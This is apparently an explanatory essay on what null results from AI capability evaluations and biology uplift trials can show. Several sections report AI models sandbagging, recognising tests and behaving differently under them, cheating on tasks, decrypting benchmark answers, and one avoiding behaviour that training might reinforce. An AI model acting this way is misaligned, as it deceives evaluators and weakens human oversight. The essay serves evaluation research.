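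Training on demonstrations from one branch of mathematics completely unlocked the other branches, and training on one subject often unlocked subjects that the researchers had locked with different passwords. On the multiple-choice questions, the effect varied by subject. Training on a kind of problem that had never been locked did little to unlock the locked kinds.

When testers can recognise a good answer but can't write one, they can use reinforcement learning, for example by having the model attempt many problems, training it on its best answers and repeating. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code critiques, as long as the locked model's visible answers were good enough to start from. It worked much less well in mathematics, where a model imitating the weakest Pythia model hardly ever got a problem right, so there were few correct answers to reward.

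### How many controls it takes

These experiments show that fine-tuning can find hidden abilities, but interpreting a null result requires an estimate of how reliably it does so. The rule of three applies to positive controls as well. If the method finds a hidden capability with probability *s*, it finds all of *k* independent ones with probability *s*ᵏ. If testers find all *k*, setting *s*ᵏ to 0.05 gives a 95% lower confidence bound on *s* of 0.05^(1/*k*).

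The last column of the table shows how strong a null result is at that bound, assuming that a model without the capability always fails and that there are enough runs to make bad luck negligible.

| Controls, all found | Sensitivity is at least (95% confidence) | A null result favours absence by at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 10 | 74% | 3.9 to 1 |
| 59 | 95% | 20 to 1 |
| 299 | 99% | 100 to 1 |

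To support the 100-to-1 odds the museum needed in the earlier example, the staff would have to test 299 models and find the hidden ability in every one. The thousands of problems in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments don't count towards this total, because the same lock applies to every problem given to a locked model.

Later researchers have used more controls, and more varied ones. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tests a recovery method on five kinds of planted underperformance, including eleven password-locked models and a model that learned to underperform through reinforcement learning. Even if a method worked on all eleven locked models, that would show with 95% confidence only that its sensitivity is at least 76%. The method also needs examples of the same model performing honestly, which are easy to get when the researchers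 hold the password but may not exist otherwise.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, looked inside four models instructed to underperform. They switched off some of the components whose connections to one another had weakened most, which recovered more of the suppressed score than switching off the same number at random. They also tested the intervention on a model that was performing honestly, and its accuracy fell by at most 1.25 percentage points. Without that check, testers could not tell whether a failure after the intervention meant that the ability was missing or that they had damaged it.

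### An auditing game

In these experiments the researchers knew which models were hiding capabilities, which a real tester wouldn't know. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the real tester's position in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared the models, and a second team, the auditors, had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks.

There were two games, a practice game and a harder final one. Each had five models, two of them sandbagging and three honest. A model counted as sandbagging if it did at least ten percentage points better on some task when it had its password. The preparers could give any model odd but harmless habits, so that strange behavior would not prove sandbagging. The auditors had 40 person-hours for the practice game. For the final, they had 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, then another 80 with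 training allowed. They could compare each model with a weaker one they knew to be honest.

In the first part of the final, the auditors correctly classified one of the five models. They wrongly suspected all three honest models, and the only model they were confident about releasing was a sandbagger. Once they could train the models, they classified two correctly.

Someone tossing a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time, and one or none 19% of the time, so these scores don't show that the auditors were worse than guessing. The auditors identified one of the two sandbaggers in the practice game and one of the two at the end of the final. Even if we pool these games, which differed in difficulty, two out of four is compatible with a true detection rate from 7% to 93%. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate this rate.

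The more useful finding is that training on one correct demonstration of the task elicited full performance from every sandbagging model. For one model, the researchers established this only after the game because the auditors had run out of time. Training on other tasks did not reliably do the same.

But the same training also raised some honest models' scores. One honest model gained ten percentage points on difficult science questions, and the auditors took this as a sign of sandbagging. In the noughts-and-crosses task, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. An improved score on that task therefore doesn't show what the model could do before the training.

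False alarms like these matter more to someone who wants to know whether a model is hiding something than to someone who wants to know what it can do. If training raises the museum's model from no successes to ten, the staff have learned that a user who can train the model could revive the program, whatever the reason for the earlier failures. If training doesn't raise the score, the null result is stronger, because even a method that tends to find too much found nothing. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers prioritize training models on the tasks in their tests over trying to catch sandbagging.

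### Whether planted abilities are easier to find

Galileo's telescope measured Jupiter's size well but gave false sizes for the stars, whose real discs appear too small for a small telescope to show. Similarly, a method that reveals the hidden capabilities of password-locked models may still fail on models that underperform naturally.

Planted concealment is probably easier to undo. Researchers add it to a finished model with a modest amount of training, and a modest amount of further training may remove it. In one check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on the weak answers the models were already giving. This should have taught the models nothing, but their scores on two of the four main tasks rose slightly. The hidden ability may also be unusually easy to recover because the researchers had just trained the model to perform well at that task whenever it saw the password.

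Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this objection with the toy problem, comparing small models that had been locked after training with others that had learned the lock from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock to the same degree, but the total was still small. This is some reassurance that the results don't depend entirely on a superficial lock. But the models had only 18 million parameters and the task was artificial, so that factor may not carry over to a large model.

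A real sandbagging model might also respond to the elicitation itself. A model with a reason to underperform could, in principle, notice that it was being trained and adjust its behaviour. A password-locked model only follows a fixed rule, so experiments on it don't test whether elicitation can overcome such reasoning. There are early signs of this reasoning, though they are a long way from hiding a dangerous capability. OpenAI describes an internal model that sometimes considered, during reinforcement learning, how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models. In some of the examples, it avoided behaviour that training could reinforce.

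The objection is weaker for detection. A model that decides on its own to underperform may have to work out when and how to do it, and that reasoning might appear in its written thoughts. Planted sandbagging doesn't require this reasoning. Taylor and colleagues therefore think real sandbaggers could be easier to catch than their planted ones, though harder if the real ones adapt.

Most elicitation failures involve no concealment. GPT-4 Turbo's improvement at exploiting memory flaws, for example, came from better software around the model. Experiments with password-locked models can't show whether testers would have found that improvement. Greenblatt and colleagues say their method covers only abilities that some prompt could bring out, not those that tools or extensive further training might add.

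So testers' measured sensitivity to planted abilities is probably higher than their sensitivity to natural ones, and even a small share of cases unlike the controls can greatly weaken a null result. Suppose that 90% of the ways the museum's model might be hiding its ability resemble the controls, and that the staff find all of those but only half of the remaining 10%. They would then miss a capable model 5% of the time, which limits the evidence from a null result to 20 to 1 even with perfect results on the controls. More password-locked models would not help. The staff would need controls of the kinds they had been missing, just as Galileo needed a known object too small for his telescope to resolve.

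### Models that recognise tests

Sandbagging in tests is more of a worry if models can tell a test from real use, and increasingly they can. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, a model that was guessing would rate the test as more test-like half the time. The weakest models did so about 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, 89%. The newest model did best within each of the three closed families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

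This was also a capability test, and it had its own elicitation problems. Questions that worked well on one model could get near-random answers from another, so Li and colleagues chose a separate set for each model. They treat the results as an upper limit on how well a model would recognise tests unprompted, reasoning that a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which they did not check.

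*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that six models with published weights all distinguish tests from real use somewhere in their internal activity. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models.

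In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), however, 11 of 15 models treated the situation as a test in less than 5% of their written reasoning, in every experimental condition. This is also a null result, and what it rules out depends on how often a model that recognises a test mentions it in its reasoning. Researchers have started to build a positive control for this too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model with a planted habit that marks when it has taken a prompt for a test, so the researchers can find cases where it recognised the test without mentioning it.

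### What models do with the recognition

Recognising a test and doing worse on it are separate things. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one group that found the two vary independently and another that found a reasoning model's statements about being tested have little effect on its behaviour.

When recognizing a test does affect a model's score, it can raise or lower it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test of web research it was taking, then found the encrypted answers and decrypted them, which raises a score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites experiments in which models scored lower on capability tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. Those experiments show that models can act on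 a reason to fail when given one, but not how often they would come up with such a reason themselves.

OpenAI researchers found that a model's beliefs about what a test is for may affect its behaviour more than knowing that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in safety tests and in similar real situations. The tests looked at how an AI agent responds to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle partway through a long task. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they were being tested. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring made a large difference, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was right or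 wrong.

More recent models may react more strongly to simply being told that they are being tested. In a quick experiment that peralice (2026) calls very tentative, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* tested the effect of adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts with the line and 34% without it. The line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 53% of attempts with it and 57% without it.

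Anthropic's own figures also suggest a rise. The company audits its models' behaviour in simulated situations and uses readings of their internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test shaped a choice. It found that awareness had done so in 43% of audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company doesn't report how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse. The objection is fair, because the results would hardly suffer if awareness only changed the wording of replies, but the audits would be misleading if it stopped the model from doing something harmful.

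### Which null results this weakens

Most of this evidence is about how a model chooses to behave. A test that finds no bad behaviour depends on the model acting as it would in real use, so this kind of null result is weakened most when the model recognises the test. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the testers usually tell the model to do the task, and it doesn't matter whether the model knows it is being tested as long as it tries.

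For recognition to produce a false null result about a capability, three things have to happen. The model must recognise the test (with probability *r*), it must then hold back enough to fail (*h*), and the testers' elicitation must not undo this (*u*). The chance that a capable model slips through in this way is

*r* × *h* × *u*.

Suppose the museum's model recognises 90% of tests and sandbags on 5% of those. If the staff use only prompts that have no effect on sandbagging, so that *u* is 1, the model hides its capability 4.5% of the time, and even an unlimited run of failures can favour absence by at most 22 to 1. If training on the task would undo the sandbagging in 80% of cases, the figure falls to 0.9% and the limit rises to 111 to 1. These numbers are invented, and researchers know least about *h*. But they show that a null result can still be useful evidence when the model recognises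 most tests, and that training can make that evidence much stronger.

Null results from prompting alone are therefore the most likely to miss a capability the model has. Developers sometimes acknowledge this, as Anthropic does in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It lists a remaining risk of sandbagging among its reasons for limited confidence, because it had not fine-tuned the model on the specific tasks. For one group of tests, the company says that bringing out a substantially higher capability, if the model has one, would take fine-tuning that nobody had attempted.

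Some developers also test a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Anthropic tested such a version of Claude Opus 5 and reported that it was still "well below" the capability needed to run an influence operation by itself. This method addresses refusal, a common reason models fail dangerous-capability tests, but not sandbagging, since a model can agree to a task and then do it badly on purpose. In Taylor and colleagues' game, training the sandbagging models not to refuse did not recover their hidden performance.

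A null result is much stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability if the testers have also trained the model on good demonstrations of the task and its score still hasn't risen. Both sets of experiments with planted abilities suggest that such training usually brings out an ability the model has, often with a single example. It also helps if the testers have seen the same training work on positive controls for the same kind of task, because the results for code critiques and multiple-choice questions were so different. The model must also be able to imitate the demonstrations, and nobody can write them for abilities beyond any human's.

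Reinforcement learning gives weaker support, because a model that deliberately fails every time earns no reward, just like one that can't do the task. If the museum's staff offered their model a reward for each working chess program and it produced none in thousands of attempts, they would have ruled out bad luck and bad prompting as explanations, but not deliberate failure.

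## Trials that measure whether AI helps people do dangerous work

Training a model on demonstrations helps testers find out what the model can do, but someone who wants to cause harm also has to be able to use it. For example, a model can describe how to grow human cells, but a person still has to grow them. Uplift trials therefore test people and models together to measure uplift, which is how much an AI model improves what people can do.

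### What an uplift trial compares

Suppose the computer museum recruits 150 visitors who have never programmed and gives them a day to get the chess program running. It draws lots to decide who may use the model in addition to the internet. Drawing lots makes the two groups alike on average, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the model. If *p*₁ is the success rate with the model and *p*₀ the rate without it, the museum can express uplift as a difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, or as a ratio, *p*₁/*p*₀.

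The trial might find no uplift even if the model can revive the program by itself. The visitors might ask it vague questions or ignore its good advice. Or both groups might succeed because a video online shows every step. But a model that can't revive the program alone might still help people by explaining error messages. A null result therefore applies to these visitors using this model for a day, compared with what they could have done without it.

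Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials or were running one. The interviews covered 16 trials, half of which had about 110 participants or fewer. The interviewees' main worry was that standard trial methods assume a stable treatment and a clear comparison condition, while AI models and people's skill with them change during a trial. The comparison condition is also shifting, because so many everyday tools now include AI that it is hard to give participants internet access without it.

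A developer could instead compare its new model with the previous one, but small gains can then add up undetected. If five successive models each add three percentage points to people's success rate, each trial may be too small to detect the gain, even though the models have added fifteen points in total.

### The Active Site trial

The largest public trial of novices in a biology laboratory took place in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The research nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt five tasks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use.

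Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI models. A random draw then put 77 people in the AI group and 76 in the internet group. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The internet group's computers blocked AI models. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

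Three of the tasks made up the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together they stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three as the main outcome.

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, one or two lucky participants could substantially change a result like this. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.2.

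### How large an effect the trial could have missed

When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the sequence. That would have meant about 14 successes against 31. For a 90% chance of detecting a true difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

*n* = 8.57 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

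people. The planned rates give 72, close to the 75 that the researchers aimed for. If the internet group's rate is 6.6% and the ratio between the groups stays the same, the formula gives about 275. To detect a doubling from 1% to 2%, each group would need about 2,500.

Statisticians call a trial's sensitivity its power, meaning its probability of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues measured the effect as a ratio of odds, where the odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes in the internet group, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would have meant a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, which would have meant a rise to about 17%.

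Tanboga (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, warns against calculating power after a trial, because power based on the observed effect only repeats the information in the significance test. Hong and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using hypothetical effects instead, but the 95% interval shows more directly what the trial ruled out.

The trial excluded the planned effect when measured as a difference in percentage points, but not when measured as a ratio. The planned ratio of 2.1 lies inside the interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The planned gain of 21.6 percentage points lies above the 95% interval for the observed difference, which was −1.4 points with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9.

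These intervals are compatible because the internet group's true rate is also uncertain. Multiplying its observed rate of 6.6% by 2.62 gives 17%, a gain of more than ten points. But a ratio of 2.62 fits the results best if the true rates were about 3% without AI and 8% with it, a gain of only five points.

Because success rates were low, the trial could detect a smaller percentage-point gain than planned, but only a larger ratio between the two groups' success rates. At the planned rates, its detection limit was a gain of about 22 points, or a ratio of 2.1. With a success rate of 6.6% in the internet group, the same formula puts the detection limit at about 23% success in the AI group, which is a gain of 16 points and a ratio of 3.5.

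Whether the difference or the ratio is the better measure depends on how closely the trial matches a real attack. If a hundred people attempted the same sequence under the same conditions, a gain of 6.9 points would mean about seven more successes, so the difference would be a natural measure of the extra harm. But real attacks may be much harder than the trial. Hong and colleagues left out buying the materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified some tasks. If only one novice in a thousand would succeed at the real thing without AI, a gain of 6.9 points would multiply the success rate by 70. The trial's limit on the difference would then be far too loose to reassure anyone. The limit on the ratio would be more useful, but only if AI multiplies the chance of success by about the same factor for easy and hard tasks, which nobody has shown.

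Tanboga says researchers should decide before a trial on the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether the interval excludes it. He calls a trial "negative" if it excludes a worthwhile benefit, "neutral" if it also excludes a worthwhile harm, and "inconclusive" if the interval is too wide to do either. His guide cites a 1978 review of 71 supposedly negative medical trials, of which only 6% had a 90% chance of detecting a 25% improvement.

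By this standard, the Active Site trial is negative if the smallest gain that matters is ten percentage points, and inconclusive if it is a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much uplift for novices is meaningful. Until people agree on a threshold, and on whether to express it in percentage points or as a ratio, either description of the result can be correct.

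### Signs of a smaller effect

The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks.

| Task | AI group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. The closest was for growing cells, with a P value of 0.059 against the usual threshold of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at this task (P = 0.025). The researchers had planned this second analysis, but they did not adjust for testing several tasks. A Bonferroni correction for the four tasks they tested as secondary outcomes would have lowered the threshold to 0.0125, and neither result would have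 met it.

The AI group also succeeded in growing cells about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues had planned to analyze timing as an exploratory measure.

The researchers added another analysis only after seeing how few people had completed the core sequence. It pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. It estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%. (The upper limit matches the one for the main outcome by coincidence.) Pooling uses more of the data, but it assumes that the effects on different tasks are related. Researchers who choose a method after seeing disappointing results also have more freedom to find something encouraging.

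Finally, Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into steps and compared how far people got. At 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group got that far. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three, so a group in which more people start will tend to be ahead at later steps too. A statistical model that allowed for the order of the steps put the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. This analysis was also exploratory, but the researchers had registered a simpler measure of partial progress in advance, and the AI group did better on it in three of the four tasks.

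AI probably helped these novices a little, mainly in getting started and in growing cells. The trial did not settle whether it helped more of them finish.

### Whether the surprise made it informative

Luca Righetti of METR, one of the trial's two senior authors, argues that the result was very informative. It surprised most experts and forecasters, and some of them lowered their estimates of the risk. It also showed how well novices do with the internet alone, which people had disagreed about. He says this will help policymakers interpret a later trial if it finds a gain of 15 percentage points.

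There is good evidence that the result was a surprise. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table compares their median predictions with the planners' assumptions and the result. The ratios and gains come from the medians.

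| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 | 21.6 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 | 15 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 8 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 |
| 95% interval | | | 0.24 to 2.62 | −9.9 to 6.9 |

The trial ruled out every gain in the table but none of the ratios. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed with AI. Four of the 77 succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 13% for the success rate, regardless of what happened in the other group. This may be the trial's firmest finding, and it matters for safety because it puts an upper limit on the share of similar people who could have completed the sequence in eight weeks with mid-2025 models.

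It is much less clear that the forecasters were wrong about how much AI multiplies success. They also overestimated the internet group's success rate, so part of what surprised them was how hard the tasks were. If they had known that 6.6% of the internet group would succeed, and had kept their ratio of 2.3, they would have expected about 11 or 12 successes in the AI group. But with five successes in the internet group, the AI group needed 13 for a statistically significant difference, so the trial could easily have produced a null result even if the forecasters' ratio was right.

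Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the trial's results and asked them again about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause a trillion dollars of damage. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions by then, so the trial may not account for the whole change. A likelihood ratio of about two-thirds, which is fairly weak evidence, would produce a fall of this size.

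The forecasters would have taken a positive result more seriously. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, they gave a median risk of 0.7%. This asymmetry makes sense because a null result among novices leaves many other routes to an outbreak open, while a fivefold improvement would mean many more people could attempt one.

Righetti is therefore right that people learned something from the trial, especially about novices' abilities. But how surprising a result is depends on what people believed beforehand. It is a poor guide to what the trial could have missed, because the result of a trial with a broken incubator would also have surprised the forecasters.

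A trial could guard against this by adding a positive control, a third group with help that is known to work, such as an experienced tutor. If people with a tutor also rarely finished, the staff would know that eight weeks was too short to show much uplift from anything. The Active Site trial had only two groups.

### When the work is on a computer

In another trial, AI helped novices a great deal. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with or without access to several AI models. Participants had up to 13 hours for some of the problems. The models were of about the same generation as those in the Active Site trial.

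Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy itself rose by about 12 percentage points, to about three and a half times its original level. The Active Site trial's odds ratio was 0.78, with an interval of roughly 0.2 to 3, so its results fit poorly with a relative effect in the laboratory as large as Zhang and colleagues' best estimate for work on a computer.

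*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, draws on these two trials and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. This is plausible, but the trials also differed in their participants, tasks and how long people worked. Zhang and colleagues studied two small groups. Ten people without a scientific background worked on many questions, alternating between working with and without AI, while 47 people with scientific training and programming experience mostly did one task each. A few participants found some of the questions posted online.

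One of the eight sets, a long virology problem, showed no uplift. People with AI scored 0.53 on average and people without it scored 0.58. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they had given everyone the paper that contained the key method. AI might have helped most with finding that paper. As with the museum's online video, a good enough alternative can hide the value of a capable model. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem.

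The trial gives direct evidence that a person with a model can do worse than the model alone. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 0.49 by itself, while novices using AI scored 0.25. On another set, the scores were 0.61 and 0.42. On a very difficult general exam, however, novices using AI scored higher than the best model alone, 0.28 to 0.21.

On three of the four sets where a comparison was possible, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. The experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may explain some of the novices' advantage. Still, the results make it hard to argue that the Active Site participants failed because the models of the time knew too little biology to help anyone.

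### Whether novices are the right people to test

An experienced biologist can ask a model precise questions and notice when an answer is wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may therefore gain more from AI than complete novices. If so, trials on novices may reveal the danger only after models have been helping more skilled people for some time. Some past attackers had such skills. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had graduate degrees in science.

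There is also a good argument for testing novices. Far more people lack biological training than have it, so a small increase in what each novice could do might add more to the total risk than a larger increase among trained people. Trials of the two groups address different threats, and a null result in one doesn't rule out an effect in the other.

Hong and colleagues tested whether prior experience changed how AI affected participants' performance at growing cells, and found no significant sign of this. But the participants had so little experience that we can infer almost nothing from this result about trained biologists.

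Anthropic has tested experts on written and computer-based work. In a 2025 trial, people with doctorates who used its model Claude Opus 4.5 did about twice as well on a virus reconstruction problem as people with only the internet. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a later trial in which expert biologists wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it. The difference was statistically significant, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

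This last trial found uplift but did not show that anyone could produce a workable plan, so it is a null result only on the second question. The second finding is the more reassuring one, but a modest further improvement in the models could reverse it. Neither trial tested whether the experts could carry out their plans in a laboratory.

Two null results from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. RAND, an American research organisation, found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without the AI models of the time. Some participants had trouble because the models refused to answer. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model improved the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The experts' larger gain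 fits the idea that skilled people get more out of AI, though the trial was too small to establish this.

### Whether people used the models well

In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model given a photograph of a cell culture might detect a problem that a novice would miss. Participants' total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Elicitation therefore depended on participants who had just had four hours of training, and a more practised group might have done better.

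Hong and colleagues point out that people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, which is evidence against a simple link between use and success. But this null result is weak. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavier use could have more than doubled the odds of success. People also chose how much to use the models, and if those who were struggling asked for more help, this would hide a benefit.

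The trial is still valid even though participants used AI poorly. If the worry is about novices, their mistakes are part of what the trial should measure, and a real novice may get no training at all. But poor use does limit how long the result will stay true, because people are getting better at using AI and companies are making it easier to use. A determined attacker might also practise for longer than eight weeks, or ask for help on a forum, which the trial didn't allow. Righetti himself warns that trials like this one may underestimate what people could do in the real world.

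### How quickly the result goes out of date

The models used in the trial are now more than a year old. Whether this matters depends partly on why the novices failed. Better models could make a large difference if the advice was bad, but might not help much if the novices were simply clumsy in the laboratory.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks to find out. They looked at the DNA assembly task. People first had to choose the right pieces and method, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then do the hands-on work. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, but only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that the hands-on work was the main obstacle.

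But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people had both the right pieces and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore up to 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of 12 out of 56, or 21%. People who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, so those who chose wrongly might not have reached 41% even with the right advice.

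Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This is good evidence that one cause of the null result has weakened. It doesn't show how much uplift a new trial would find, because better advice helps only if people follow it and can do the rest of the work. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. They made those predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues' analysis came out.

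Participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through the trial, so the result doesn't describe any single model. Righetti counts four leading models released while the trial was running, and notes that companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

He proposes running a large trial about every six months and using quicker tests for models released in between. The large trials would show how well the quicker tests predict what people can do. He thinks finding people who can run such a trial well is harder than funding it. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year, while its $1.9 million cost was comparable to that of a leading biology benchmark, and adding another model costs little once the participants are in place. Trials with experts will be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit and it is less clear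 how to measure success at original research. He wants researchers to start testing designs for expert trials now, and companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed.

The six-month schedule works only if the company can still act on a late result. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards when a trial finds uplift, but it can't take back copies of a model it has published for download. Righetti accepts that his proposal doesn't work for downloadable models, or where even a few months of higher risk would be too dangerous.

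## Null results that later tests overturned

Newer models may already have made the Active Site trial out of date, but they don't make it wrong about the models it tested. Some null results are wrong even about the model they tested, and people discover this when they retest that model with better prompts or tools.

If the computer museum's staff install a compiler and the same model then revives the chess program, their first test was insensitive. If a different model revives the program a year later, the first result may still have been correct about the old model, though it no longer describes what AI can do. Only the first kind of reversal is evidence about the quality of the original test.

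### The same model, tested again

GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71% on memory flaws is a case of the first kind. The 5% came from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark Meta published in April 2024. Meta's researchers took the low scores as a sign that language models would not soon change how people attack and defend software. Two months later, Google's Project Naptime let GPT-4 Turbo reason at length and gave it ordinary programming tools and an automatic check on its answers. On a harder group of memory flaws in the same benchmark, the best score rose from 24% to 76%.

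The 71% is a fairer comparison with the original 5% than the 100%, which the model reached with several attempts. Even a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

An older case comes from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (2022), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues picked out 23 tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater. OpenAI's Codex beat the average rater on five of them when it answered directly, and on 17 when the examples in the prompt included step-by-step reasoning. Its average score rose from 57% to 74%.

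Testers still miss abilities in recent models. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI model can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. In December 2025 the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, whose team built the benchmark, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's software and 78% with Anthropic's Claude Code. The score rose to 95% after the team corrected grading errors. Kapoor suspected that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code. If so, a test using software that suited an older model could underestimate its successor.

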